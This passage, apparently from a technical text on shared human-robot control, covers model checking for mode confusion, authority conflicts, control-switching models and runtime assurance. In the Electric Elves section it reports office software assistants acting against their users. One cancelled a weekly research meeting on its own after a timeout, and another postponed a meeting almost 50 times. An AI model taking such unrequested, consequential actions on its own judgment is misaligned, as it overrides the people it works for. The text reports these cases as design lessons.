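In the first formula, "operator" and "software" mean that their commands are reaching the motors. The table satisfies this formula almost by definition, since the machine is in one state at a time and each state limits α. The formula can fail when the console, the planner and the motor controller each keep their own copy of the state. For example, a planner would violate it by continuing to send queued movements for one cycle after the operator reclaims control.

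The second property started out as "stop is reachable from every state". LTL can't express that, because an LTL formula describes what happens on every run, not what could happen on some run. The property can be written in CTL, a related logic, as AG EF stop. But this is a weak requirement, since a machine without a stop button would meet it as long as a lost signal could stop the arm. The LTL version in the table is closer to what people expect of a stop button.

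The five-state machine fails it. Suppose the arm has stopped because of a lost signal, the signal has returned and the stick is centred. A colleague presses the stop button in the same 10 ms cycle as the operator presses restart. The stop transition applies in "any state but stop", so the controller ignores the colleague's press. The restart guard checks only whether the original cause has gone, so the brakes release. If the stop button stays down, the arm stops again one cycle later, but a controller that registers only the moment of pressing loses the command. This case is easy to miss when reading the table row by row. The restart row also needs a guard that checks that nobody is pressing the stop button.

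The third property holds. The fourth fails as written, because □◇ means "again and again without end" and a stubborn operator can press the assist button after every override. The counterexample is a loop of events that she can repeat forever. A designer might accept this, since she chooses to restart the help each time. The property that the machine does satisfy is conditional:

(◇□¬ask) ⇒ ¬(□◇assist ∧ □◇override)

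Here "ask" means pressing the assist button. If she never presses it after some point, the cycle ends, because each override cancels permission.

The fifth property depends on the clock. In a model without time, the search finds a run in which the operator never answers, nothing else happens and the 10 s timer never expires. The engineer has to either assume that the timer keeps running or put a counter in the model.

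### A fault in the return from override

The five properties do not cover what the operator believes. To check for mode confusion, engineers add a second state machine for her belief about the current mode and run both machines on the same events. They then check □(machine = belief), which means that the actual mode always matches the one she believes is active.

Suppose a designer adds the history transition that the specification left out, so that safety override returns the arm to whichever state it was in before. The operator has learnt from the original rules that she has control after an override. The search then finds this sequence:

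| Event | Machine | Operator's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Power-on | Stop | Stop |
| She presses restart | Human control | Human control |
| She presses the assist button | Human control, permission on | Human control, permission on |
| Left bottle stays at 0.8 or more for 0.5 s | Robot assist | Robot assist |
| Collision predicted | Safety override | Safety override |
| Path clear, stick centred | Robot assist | Human control |

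No shorter sequence produces a mismatch. The result could be unpleasant, because in robot assist the arm can move while the stick is centred. If the software commands 2 cm/s and α is 0.5, the arm starts moving at 1 cm/s towards the spot where a colleague's hand has just been. The lamp turns blue, but the operator may be looking at the hand and miss it.

### Rushby's autopilot

This way of looking for mode confusion comes from aviation. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) applies it to a problem in the autopilot of the MD-88 airliner. In a NASA study, 22 airline crews flew realistic simulator missions. One captain, cleared to climb to 5,000 feet, set that altitude, which armed the autopilot's "capture" function to level the aircraft off there. As the aircraft approached 5,000 feet, the autopilot switched by itself to a levelling-off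 mode and disarmed capture. A tenth of a second later the captain adjusted the climb rate, which took the autopilot out of the levelling-off mode. With capture disarmed, nothing limited the climb. The captain remarked, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

Rushby modelled the autopilot with two variables, a climb mode with four possible values and whether capture was armed. He modelled the pilot's belief with one, whether the aircraft would level off at the chosen altitude. The belief matches the autopilot if the pilot expects capture exactly when capture is armed or the aircraft is already levelling off. The search tool Murφ took 0.24 s to find a counterexample in which capture is armed, the aircraft approaches the altitude, and the climb mode then changes.

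Leveson and Palmer had already found this flaw by checking a formal specification by hand. They proposed keeping capture armed until the aircraft reached its altitude. When Rushby checked their repair with Murφ, he found that pressing "altitude hold" during the climb now disarmed capture without the pilot expecting it. He undid that part of the change, then found that pressing the capture button a second time during levelling-off disarmed capture, but the aircraft levelled off anyway. After he made the autopilot ignore the button in that phase, the search covered all 7 remaining states without finding a mismatch.

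Although the model fits on a page, two successive repairs each introduced or exposed a new surprise. This seems a better argument for automatic checking than the original surprise, which people had found without it. Designers change transition tables often, and each re-check took Rushby less than a quarter of a second.

He put the pilot's expectation in a second machine because LTL describes beliefs badly. For example, "arming capture eventually leads to level flight" needs the exception "unless the pilot disarms it", which is awkward to write as a formula but simple as a transition. He also left out much of the physics, so the model allowed impossible sequences, such as approaching the same altitude twice in succession. If a safety property, which states that something bad never happens, holds in this looser model, it also holds in the real system, which has fewer possible behaviours. The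 same inference fails for liveness properties, which state that something good eventually happens (for example, that every clarification ends), because the more restricted real system might get stuck first.

Rushby then modelled a forgetful pilot by adding an event, "whoops", that flips the pilot's belief at any moment, and Murφ found many mismatches. They disappeared when he gave the autopilot a light that shows when capture is armed, had the pilot read it before every action, and checked agreement only after those actions. Neither of the last two simplifications suits every machine. The captain in the simulator acted a tenth of a second after the mode changed, too soon to have read any light. Checking only after actions can be too late for an arm that creeps towards a bottle by itself, because it can do harm before the operator's next action.

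Rushby wrote that he had no idea whether his model matched the real MD-88 autopilot, as his purpose was to explain the method.

### What the display has to show

In the early 2000s, Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed a related way to compare a model of the machine, a model of what the user has learnt about it, and the display that connects them. The user model changes state in response to the user's actions and what the display shows. Running it alongside the machine model can reveal three kinds of fault.

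- In an error state, the user model is in one mode and the machine is in another, as after the faulty override.
- In a blocking state, the machine offers a change that the user model lacks. If the arm's instruction card didn't mention that the reclaim button works during clarification, the operator might sit out the 10 s.
- In an augmenting state, the user model contains a change that the machine won't make. An operator trained on the two-state version might push the stick to cancel the robot's help, but in the five-state version she would only be steering alongside it.

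The last case leads to an error state after four events, even though the machine's rules contain no fault. Whether the check succeeds depends on the engineer's choice of user model, and trainees, experts and people who have switched from an older system each need a different model.

A user can't predict the next state if one display stands for two conditions in which the same event has different results. Rushby reports that Degani and Heymann described an autopilot of the time with this kind of problem. The arm avoids one instance of it because the blue dot beside the white lamp shows the operator whether help might start by itself. Another instance remains because her screen doesn't show the gap in probabilities that decides whether a weakening prediction leads to a question or to human control. The lamp shows her afterwards which of the two happened, and that is enough to prevent an error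 state.

### Checking robots

Recent robot projects check similar machines with newer tools. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a robot that inspects radioactive areas. A "safety wrapper" forwards or suppresses each command from the operator or the navigation software. It has three modes: patrol at full speed, caution at reduced speed once the radiation dose passes one threshold, and emergency retrieval once the dose passes a higher one, when the robot halts and waits for someone to recover it.

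The engineers drew the modes in RoboChart, a notation for robot state machines, and translated them into a process language that includes time. They then used the FDR4 checker to compare the result with timed requirements. Two of these requirements were that the speed changes as soon as the wrapper detects a hazard and that the robot never leaves emergency retrieval by itself. The second is a stricter form of the rule that only a restart ends a stop.

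These checks cover only the robot's own behaviour. The wrapper could suppress a command correctly every time and still leave the operator wondering why the robot wasn't responding. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026), which derives formal requirements for robots that help people dress, notes that an earlier set of requirement patterns for mobile robots has a similar gap because it doesn't explicitly capture the human team member.

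### Detecting a conflict over authority

Even an operator who knows the current state may want something else from the robot than its software does. Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, treat authority as a relation between two agents and a resource, such as a robot's navigation. They distinguish three strengths of control:

- access, where an agent can use the resource
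- pre-emptability, where it can also take the resource from the other agent whenever it needs to
- control guarantee, where the other agent can't take the resource back

Tessier and Dehais draw the combinations as a Petri net, a state diagram in which tokens mark the current conditions. If both agents have only access to a resource, each waits for the other to finish, and they cooperate. If both have pre-emptability, they can take the resource from each other indefinitely. Tessier and Dehais call this situation "competition" and consider it inefficient or even dangerous.

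On the bottle task, the operator and the software are in the competitive condition while permission is on, since either can change the division of control without asking the other. Reclaiming control switches permission off, which ends the competition. During an override, the safety function has a control guarantee, so the operator has no access to the arm. A designer can read all of this from the table before building anything.

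Tessier and Dehais also want to detect conflicts while the system is running. One sign of a conflict is an inconsistent state, such as a Petri net from which no transition can occur. Another is measurements that match a model of unwanted behaviour, including the operator's.

Tessier and Dehais describe an experiment at ISAE, a French aerospace institute, in which a ground robot searched for targets with a remote operator. When it found one, the operator took manual control to identify it. The experimenter then triggered a battery failure, which made the robot drive back to base by itself. The screen showed the change in three places: the battery icon went from green to orange, the mode label blinked twice as it changed from "manual" to "supervised", and the words "Back to base" appeared. Of 13 operators, 9 didn't realise what the robot was doing, and eye tracking showed that they hadn't looked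 at any of the three. They were watching the camera picture and kept trying to identify the target while the robot was trying to return to base. Tessier and Dehais call this narrowing of attention "attentional tunnelling".

In a second experiment with 11 people, the screen replaced the camera picture for 4 s with the message "Battery failure, robot returning to base". Nine gave control back immediately. The other two said they had understood but thought they had time to finish. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the groups are small and the paper doesn't mention a comparison group in the second experiment that saw only the ordinary alarms. It was probably large, since all 11 understood the situation.

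To detect tunnelling automatically, the researchers combined eye movements and heart rate into an alert level, and they show results for two participants. For the participant who never noticed the conflict, the level stayed high until the end. For the other, it fell from high to low within about 10 s of the conflict ending. Two cases are too few to estimate how often the detector would raise a false alarm or miss someone who is tunnelling.

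The first experiment raises doubts about proofs that rely on the operator reading a display. Rushby's forgetful pilot is safe because she reads the light before every action. Most of the ISAE operators didn't read three indicators on the screen in front of them. The faulty override similarly involves an unexpected event, an operator absorbed in something else, and a lamp at the edge of her view.

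### Synthesis of correct assistance

Model checking can show that a design violates its specification, but the engineer must then find a better design. Synthesis uses the specification to compute a controller that meets it. A 2025 survey, *Probabilistic Model Checking*, reports a clear shift towards such "correct-by-construction" control, especially in robotics.

For shared control, the computed controller also has to leave the operator enough influence. Earlier work switched control between human and software to guarantee that temporal-logic specifications were met. In *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control*, Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2019) aimed for a guarantee while blending human and software commands, partly because people usually prefer to keep as much control as possible. In one of their examples, a wheelchair user has to leave a room where a robot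 vacuum cleaner moves at random.

The method has several steps. The researchers first describe the room as a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible states, the commands available in each, and the probability of every result. They then record people steering through a simulation of it. A technique called inverse reinforcement learning turns these recordings into a human strategy, which gives the probability that a typical user issues each command in each state. Finally, an optimisation changes that strategy as little as possible while meeting the condition

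P(φ) ≥ β

where φ is a specification such as □¬collision ∧ ◇exit, and β is a required probability, for example 0.95. Cubuktepe and colleagues put the problem in a form called quasiconvex, which a computer can solve efficiently. An earlier formulation of theirs was generally intractable.

In a small example from the paper, a system passes two decision points on the way to an unwanted state. At each point, the riskier action leads towards that state with probability 0.6 and the safer one with probability 0.4. The probability of reaching the state is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 if the system always takes the riskier action, 0.25 if it chooses at random, and 0.16 if it always takes the safer one. The limit is 0.21. If a user always prefers the riskier action, and the software switches her choice to the safer one with probability q at both points, the risk is (0.6 − 0.2q)², which falls to 0.21 when q is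 about 0.71. The software therefore has to overrule her about 71% of the time and can follow her choice the rest of the time.

This method combines the probabilities of the commands and picks one, because "up" and "right" on a grid have no weighted average, as two speeds would. A user who steers the same way twice in the same place may see the wheelchair do two different things. The risk stays within its limit, but she can't predict the next movement, which is a drawback if operators trust a robot because it is predictable. A state machine could reduce the problem by allowing such a protocol only in robot assist, with a lamp on.

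The guarantee also depends on the strategy learnt from the recordings. People may steer differently once they feel the software helping. Some of Dragan and Srinivasa's students, for instance, simply moved along with the arm, and a strategy recorded without help would describe such users poorly.

### Operators, sensors and timing

*Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, a 2026 review, lists several ways to model a person: as an adversary who does the worst possible thing, as a collaborator, or as an agent with uncertain behaviour. The checks of the five properties treated the operator as an adversary, since the model allows any button press at any step. A property proved this way holds for every operator, however tired or careless. But an adversarial operator can also break the rule against endless cycles, and a robot that has to be safe against one may hardly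 be able to help. Assuming a less adversarial operator lets the robot help more, but the guarantee then covers fewer people.

Sensors raise a similar problem. A checker can prove that the event "collision predicted" always leads to safety override, but not that the camera will detect the colleague's hand. Likewise, □(button ⇒ ◯stop) covers only presses that reach the controller. If the radio link has just failed, the arm keeps moving after the button is pressed until the lost-signal rule applies.

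The program can also differ from the model. *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca* (2025) calls it an open question how to ensure that code correctly represents a formal model. *Safe-ROS* avoids part of the problem by checking the robot's decision-making program directly, along its possible execution paths. This removes one translation step, but the proof still doesn't cover the sensors or the person.

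A formal model can include lapses, delays and faulty sensors. Rushby's "whoops" event, for example, represents a lapse. Bolton, Zheng and Kang attach probabilities to human errors in *A formal method for including the probability of erroneous human task behavior*. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (2025) checks the probability that a farm robot's ultraviolet lamp injures someone as the robot moves between rows, using a model that includes the robot's imperfect perception.

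Probabilities have to be estimated from data, though. In the ISAE experiment, 9 of 13 operators missed a mode change while absorbed in a task, which suggests a rate of 69%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 91%. A risk calculated from that rate is just as uncertain, even if the calculation is exact.

The other problem is the model's size. With a 10 ms cycle, the 10 s clarification timer has 1,000 positions. Safety override needs up to 500 positions for its 5 s limit, multiplied by 50 for the half-second of clear path. With the remaining timers, including 20 positions for the lost-signal rule, the six conditions become as many as 520,000 states. Five possible beliefs raise that to 2.6 million, and allowing for an operator who notices a lamp up to 2 s late multiplies it by 200, to about 520 million. Rushby called tens of millions of states routine for tools that list them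 one by one, and far more possible for tools that handle them in groups, but a second operator or a second arm would multiply the total again.

A coarser clock with 100 ms steps reduces the same model to about 72,000 states, but events less than a tenth of a second apart may fall in the same step, so the check could miss a problem like the captain's. The farm-robot researchers also had trouble with clocks, because people, robots and detection systems don't act in sync and are hard to fit to a single global clock. They consider the right level of abstraction essential for both a meaningful result and a manageable calculation.

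*Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines the two methods to look for automation surprises early in the design of cockpit systems. For the arm on the table, an engineer could use a small model without timers to find suspicious sequences, such as the six-row trace above, and replay each one in a simulation with realistic reaction times. The simulation wouldn't cover every case, but it could show whether the operator has half a second or five seconds to notice the blue lamp before the arm reaches anything.

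## Mathematical models of when control should change hands

The transition table lets the operator reclaim control from robot assist at any moment, and a model checker can confirm that the button for doing so works in every reachable state. Whether pressing it is worthwhile depends on how well each party would do the job, how much a change of control would disrupt it and how likely the party taking over is to be ready. Several mathematical models combine these quantities into a rule for switching.

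### Planned sequences of transfers

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) presents an early model that grew out of the Electric Elves, office software assistants used by ten researchers at the University of Southern California in the second half of 2000. An assistant had to decide, for example, whether to tell colleagues that its user would miss the start of a meeting. It could decide alone or ask the user, who usually knew better but might not answer.

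The first version of the assistant learned from examples when to ask, then waited indefinitely for a reply while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The designers added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant decided for itself. One assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because the limit had expired. Another followed a learned rule and postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

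Scerri and colleagues replaced these rules with transfer-of-control strategies. A strategy is a planned sequence of who may decide and for how long, and it can include steps that buy time, such as postponing the meeting. In their notation, H(5)A means that the human has five minutes to decide and then the agent decides. The expected value of a strategy H(T)A is

EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t)·[Q_H − W(t)] dt + [1 − F(T)]·[Q_A − W(T)]

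Here P(t) is the probability density of an answer at time t, F(T) is the probability that an answer comes by time T, Q_H and Q_A are the expected quality of the human's and the agent's decisions, and W(t) is the penalty for waiting until t.

The formula also applies to the arm's question, "Left or right?" Suppose that after a timeout the arm chose the likelier bottle by itself, instead of returning control to the operator. If she has a constant chance r per second of answering, the best time limit T satisfies

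W′(T) = r·(Q_H − Q_A)

The left side is the loss from waiting one more second, and the right side is the expected gain. If her choice is worth 4 points more than the arm's and she takes 5 s on average to answer, then r is 0.2 and another second is worth 0.8 points. If waiting loses a steady 0.5 points per second, the arm should wait as long as it takes, and if it loses a steady 1 point per second, the arm should not ask at all. A time limit makes sense only when the loss per second grows as the wait goes on. With W(t) = 0.04t², for example, the best limit is 10 s.

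The model shortens the time limit for slower users when it should lengthen it. If a user takes 10 s to answer on average, r falls to 0.1 and the best limit drops to 5 s, which is too short for someone who needs 8 s to select an answer with her eyes. This happens because r is constant, so a user who hasn't yet answered is treated as equally likely to do so in the first second and the ninth. Scerri and colleagues' general formula allows other response patterns, but they assume a constant rate when they calculate the value of strategies for the Electric Elves.

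They also found that postponing a meeting to give the user more time to respond helps most when she is moderately likely to do so. It helps little if she is about to answer anyway or will probably never answer. They proved that for any number of postponements, there are costs and response times that make it optimal, so no fixed number is always best.

The differences between strategies can be large. For a small meeting with the user in her office, deciding alone scored 14.8, asking and waiting indefinitely scored −277, and asking before deciding scored 41.9. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, deciding alone and asking before deciding both scored 14.6.

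The deployed assistants calculated their strategies with a Markov decision process of 2,800 states per meeting. Over seven months they monitored nearly 700 meetings and, according to Scerri and colleagues, never repeated the serious mistakes of the earlier version. This before-and-after comparison took place in the designers' own research group, and the designers were among the users, so it is weak evidence of how well the assistants would work for other people. But it shows that the method could run on real decisions around the clock.

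### A safe state while nobody answers

An expected-value model assigns a value to every outcome and adds up the values, weighted by probability. If the penalty for a disaster is set too low, the highest-scoring choice can be one that saves time at a small risk of disaster. Zilberstein (2015), in *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems*, instead ranks the objectives by priority.

Zilberstein defines a semi-autonomous system as one that can operate alone under some conditions but may need a person to reach its goal. It is in a live state while it can still reach the goal, with human help if necessary, and at a dead end when it no longer can. A Mars rover that meets high resistance in its wheels is in a live state if it keeps its battery charged and waits for instructions. It reaches a dead end if the battery runs flat and it can't recharge. Zilberstein proposes that a planner should first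 secure a live state and only then minimise the cost of reaching the goal. He hypothesises that a fairly small plan can often guarantee safety even when there is no time to plan the whole task.

He calls a system strong if its planning accounts for what people may do and it always maintains a safe state. This guarantee depends on a model of human behaviour that assumes the person eventually acts. A realistic model would also include delays and mistakes, so a strong system may have to overrule a command that leads to a dead end. This is another reason to rank safety override above the operator.

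The arm's stop state meets Zilberstein's requirement, but stopping wouldn't be enough for a solar-powered rover in the shade. The rover needs a fallback that works without a person, and it has to start the fallback while it still has enough battery to complete it.

### Flip-Team's two authority states

*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) presents Flip-Team, a more recent model that attaches costs directly to changes of authority. It is based on computer security models in which an attacker and a defender repeatedly seize control of the same system. In Flip-Team, the human and the robot share the goal of minimising a common cost. *Flip Co-op* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2025) presents an earlier version that also covers partners whose goals differ somewhat.

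The model has two authority states, human control and robot control. At each time step, each party either does nothing or acts, meaning that it asks for a change of control or agrees to one.

| In control now | Who acts | In control next |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Nobody, or only one party | Human |
| Human | Both | Robot |
| Robot | Nobody, or only the robot | Robot |
| Robot | Only the human | Human with probability p, otherwise robot |
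| Robot | Both | Human |

Control passes from the human to the robot only by mutual consent, much like the start of robot assist in the five-state machine. The human can try to take control back without the robot's agreement, and the attempt succeeds with probability p. The robot can't hand control to a human who isn't responding. But the model has no stop state, so a failing robot with an inattentive operator keeps operating, the case that worries Zilberstein.

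Acting costs the human h, for attention and effort, and costs the robot a. Let D be the extra future cost of leaving the robot in control, compared with having the human in control from the next step. While the robot is in control, the team has three sensible options. Measured against the cost of changing nothing, they cost:

- retaining robot control: 0
- override by the human alone: h − pD
- agreed handover to the human: h + a − D

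An override attempt carries a penalty of h whether or not it works, and it saves D only with probability p. An agreed handover always works, but the robot has to act too.

Override is cheaper than retaining when D > h/p, and cheaper than an agreed handover when D < a/(1 − p). Both can be true only if h/p < a/(1 − p). Multiplying out gives h(1 − p) < ap, and therefore

p > p* = h/(h + a)

When p is below p*, override is never the best choice, however badly the robot performs. With h = 0.3 and a = 0.2, p* is 0.6. If p is 0.7, override is the best choice for D between about 0.43 and 0.67.

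| D | Retain | Override | Agreed handover | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 − 0.35 = −0.05 | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | Override |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.3 − 0.56 = −0.26 | 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.30 | Agreed handover |

At D = 0.5, the saving would barely offset the penalty for a handover, so an attempt with a lower penalty and a 30% chance of failure is slightly better. At D = 0.8, a failed attempt would lose too much, so involving the robot is better.

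The costs also produce hysteresis without anyone designing it in. When the human has control, returning it to the robot costs h + a + D, so it is worthwhile only if D falls below −0.5. When D is between −0.5 and 0.43, whoever has control should keep it.

### An error below the threshold

The published switching rule is wrong when p is below p*. The proof in *Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) derives the condition D ≤ h/p for retaining robot control and D > a/(1 − p) for an agreed handover. If p is 0.3, these become D ≤ 1.0 and D > 0.29. Both conditions hold when D is between 0.29 and 1.0, so the proof doesn't show which option is better in that range.

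Comparing the costs directly does settle it.

| D, with p = 0.3 | Retain | Override | Agreed handover | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.10 | Retain |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.06 | −0.30 | Agreed handover |

The correct boundary is D = h + a, which is 0.5 here. The proof does not find it because it compares handover only with override, which is already ruled out below p*, and never with retaining robot control. A designer who used a/(1 − p) as the boundary would lose 0.10 by handing over at D = 0.4. One who retained robot control up to h/p, as the paper's explanation of the rule suggests, would lose 0.30 by not handing over at D = 0.8. The threshold p* is correct, and fixing the error takes one line.

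A harder problem is that the two papers define p differently. In the paper with the proof, p is the probability that an override attempt succeeds once the human has decided to intervene. *Principled Authority Switching* defines it as the likelihood that the human intervenes at all, which Banik and Hovakimyan propose to estimate by counting how often she does. Suppose the reclaim button always works but she presses it in only three of ten runs. Under the proof's definition, p is 1 and she should press whenever D exceeds h, whereas the count gives a p of 0.3, and under the rule she should never override. The formula h − pD matches the proof's definition because h applies to every attempt. A count of her attempts doesn't measure whether they succeed, and a low count may only mean that the robot was doing well.

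### The simulated descent

Banik and Hovakimyan tested the rule on a simulated drone that must descend to a target height. The simulated human brings it there quickly with a lot of effort, and the robot does so slowly with little effort. The costs h and a are 0.3 and 0.2, each multiplied by the squared deviation from the target, so p* is 0.6. They set p to 0.3 for the first 9 steps, 0.7 for the next 13 and 0.4 for the last 8, and averaged the results over 1,000 random starting positions.

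| Rule | Total cost | Changes of control | Time under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip-Team | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |
| Always human | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Always robot | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Human takes over when the error exceeds 1.0 | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |

Flip-Team's cost is 6% lower than under constant human control and 11% lower than under constant robot control. The paper's conclusion gives reductions of 35% and 47%, but its own table contradicts them, so the smaller figures are the ones to use.

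The error threshold may have performed poorly because the switching cost grows with the squared deviation, so a rule that waits for a large error switches when that cost is highest. This seems more likely than Banik and Hovakimyan's suggestion that the rule makes unnecessary changes of control, since it made about half as many changes as Flip-Team. The rule was also a weak baseline because it used the same threshold in both directions. A threshold tuned to these costs might have performed much closer to Flip-Team.

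It is also unclear which version of the rule produced the 40.5. According to the paper, the best policy under robot control has the human requesting override throughout the early and middle parts of the descent. But the paper's threshold excludes override when p is below 0.6, and p is 0.3 in the first nine steps.

No human took part in the simulation. Authority changes hands almost twice during the 3 s descent, whereas Pagliara and colleagues' bolting operator needed at least 3 s to take over once. The simulated new controller performs perfectly from the next tenth of a second, so h has to represent everything that makes a real handover difficult. The result shows that, in the model, switching can do modestly better than either party alone if people could switch instantly.

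### Proposing, evaluating and executing

In Flip-Team, the party in control simply acts, but often one party suggests an action and the other decides whether it happens. Shekhar and colleagues split such a decision into three stages: one party proposes an action, the other evaluates it, and the result determines what is executed and by whom. An ordinary Markov decision process can describe the same behaviour, but it may combine the probability that the human approves the action with the probabilities of where the robot ends up. Keeping the stages separate lets a designer change the model of the human's judgement without rewriting the model of the robot's motion.

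The separation distinguishes advice from authorisation. In both, the robot proposes an action and the human accepts it with some probability ρ. She carries out the action herself if she accepts it as advice, whereas the robot carries it out if she authorises it. If she refuses, she chooses and performs her own action. For the arm, "try the right bottle" would be advice if the operator then steered there herself, and authorisation if the arm then fetched the bottle alone.

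Shekhar and colleagues illustrate this with a choice of three bridges. Each has an immediate payoff and a chance of a later one.

| Bridge | Immediate payoff if the human crosses | Immediate payoff if the robot crosses | Later payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 10, with probability 0.8 |
| 2 | −15 | −40 | 150, with probability 0.99 |
| 3 | −15 | 20 | 112, with probability 0.9 |

The human is short-sighted and multiplies later payoffs by 0.2, while the robot multiplies them by 0.99. If the human acts alone, she takes bridge 1, which is worth 15 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 10 = 16.6 to her. If the robot acts alone, it takes bridge 3, which is worth about 120.

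If the robot advises bridge 2 and she accepts, the crossing is worth about 132. If she refuses, she takes bridge 1, which is worth 16.6. When she accepts with probability ρ, the expected value of advising is 132ρ + 16.6(1 − ρ), which exceeds the 120 from full autonomy only if ρ is above about 0.90.

On the same figures, authorisation can't beat full autonomy. If the robot itself crosses bridge 2, the penalty is 40 instead of 15, and the crossing is worth only about 107. Asking permission to cross bridge 3 yields at most 120, when the human always says yes. Advice has an advantage because the human is better than the robot at crossing bridge 2, so it makes sense for actions she performs better. Authorisation makes sense when the robot performs the action better but she can catch its errors of judgement. The bridge example doesn't include the benefit of catching errors because the robot's judgement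 is sound.

The acceptance rates are assumptions. The example supposes that the human accepts 95% of the time when she is attentive, but with a discount of 0.2 she would value bridge 2 at 14.7, slightly less than bridge 1, so she has no reason to accept that often. In the full model, attention lengthens her foresight, and a discount of about 0.21 is enough to make bridge 2 the better choice, so the conclusion depends on a small change in a number that nobody has measured. The larger test is also a computation with no participants, on a grid of 8 by 9 squares with five levels of attention.

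### Optimal rules and predictable ones

An optimal rule can respond differently to scenes that look the same to the operator. With Flip-Team's costs and D = 0.45, override is worthwhile if p is 0.7 but not if p is 0.3, and she can see neither number. The proposed running estimate of p would make this problem worse. At each step, it keeps a share λ of the old estimate and adds 1 − λ if she has just intervened. With λ = 0.9, an estimate of 0.7 drops below p* after two steps without an intervention, which take 0.2 s in the drone simulation.

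In Shekhar and colleagues' grid, the best advice just before bridge 2 is "left" at medium attention and "down" at high attention, so the advice a user gets there depends on how attentive the software judges her to be. Scerri and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied the penalty for postponing a meeting. Their assistant asked the user most often at intermediate penalties and less often at both extremes, where it could safely decide alone. Some of its other choices changed abruptly after small changes in the settings, though not near the values in actual use.

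Fixed rules are easier to learn, but they can still lead to bad decisions. Users could easily predict what the Electric Elves assistant would do after five minutes, but it still cancelled the research meeting. The fixed limit worked when the assistant's judgement was about as good as the user's and failed when it was much worse.

Where conditions are steady, a fixed rule may perform almost as well as a full optimiser. The Electric Elves also ran auctions to find a presenter for research meetings, which followed much the same course each time. Scerri and colleagues replaced the optimiser with three lines of code that gave the human a chance to decide and then let the agent do so. In replays of three recorded auctions, the optimiser would have closed them with 25%, 14% and 29% of the time left, and the simple rule with 26%, 20% and 23%.

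In Flip-Team, too, a simpler rule loses little. Suppose the team ignores p, never uses override, and makes an agreed handover whenever D exceeds h + a. If later costs stay the same, this rule loses at most p(h + a) − h in any one decision when p is above p*, and nothing when p is below it. With p = 0.7, the loss is at most 0.05, a tenth of the cost of a single handover. Surprise could easily cancel the optimal rule's small advantage. If an unexpected change of control raised the operator's cost h from 0.30 to 0.35, the optimal rule would have no advantage at D = 0.5. None of these models includes an effect of surprise on h, although trials with people could measure it.

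A rule based on D is still hard to follow unless D corresponds to something visible, such as the distance to an obstacle. In the drone simulation, it corresponds to time. Banik and Hovakimyan's policy for such systems depends only on the step number and who is in control, so a designer can calculate it beforehand and print it as a timetable that an operator could learn, with a handover to the robot near step 21. But the timetable is this simple because it leaves out the drone's actual height and speed. If robot control is better at some heights and speeds and worse at others, the published conditions for retaining control do not hold, and the rule can require a handover at every height and speed.

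As a compromise, Scerri and colleagues let users set constraints that the optimiser had to obey. Some users forbade their assistants to move meetings to lunchtime. Others required the assistant to ask them in situations where they knew they would always answer, such as when they were in their office at the time of a meeting. The optimiser then found the best strategy within these constraints. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* proposes extending such constraints to current AI agents, so that users can limit an agent's tools and the scope of its task without specifying every action.

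In the five-state machine, the transition table and its guards can play this role. An optimiser could adjust the probability threshold for starting robot assist, but only within a narrow range and between tasks. The reclaim button, the override and the stop would keep their fixed effects. Even without knowing exactly when help would begin, the operator would know which changes could happen and how to end them.

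People also adapt to rules they can't fully predict. Some users of the Electric Elves began arriving a minute or two early, in case their assistant marked them as late and postponed the meeting. That was harmless, but an operator who similarly held the stick stiffly to stop an arm from inferring her goal would make the arm's predictions worse.

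## How safety override and stop are engineered and standardised

Engineers have long-established ways of building a safety override and a stop, and standards now cover many of them.

"Override" can mean three different actions, though. Suppose the operator commands 10 cm/s towards the bottle and a colleague's hand is resting beside it.

- Limiting the command: the arm still goes where she steers it, but at 4 cm/s.
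- Replacing the commander: a safety controller ignores her stick and backs the arm away.
- Ending motion: the arm stops, and nobody's commands move it until someone restarts it.

A safety function can limit the operator's commands, temporarily replace the operator, or end motion. The operator keeps control authority under a limit and loses it during a replacement, and nobody holds it once motion ends. In the five-state machine, safety override replaces the operator with a controller that can only brake, and stop ends motion. The machine has no way to limit a command while leaving the operator in control. BUDD-e, the hospital guide robot, does use a limit, slowing down for pedestrians without changing state.

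### Runtime assurance

Software that learns to predict goals is usually too complex to verify completely. Runtime assurance lets engineers use it by adding a simple, verified backup controller and a monitor that switches to the backup before the main controller can cause harm. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute developed in the 1990s.

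The monitor works with two sets of states. The safe region S contains every state in which nothing bad is happening, such as all the positions and speeds at which the arm isn't touching anyone. The recoverable region R lies inside S and contains the states from which the simple controller can keep the system in S indefinitely. An arm that is 1 cm from a hand and moving at 50 cm/s is in S but not in R, because no brake can stop it in time. In each controller cycle of length Δt, the monitor applies this rule:

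keep the main controller only if every state it could reach within Δt lies in R

If the system starts in R, it can never leave S. Either the next state is still in R, or the monitor has already switched to the simple controller, which can keep the system in S from the current state. This holds whatever the main controller does, so engineers have to verify only the simple controller, the monitor and the switch between controllers.

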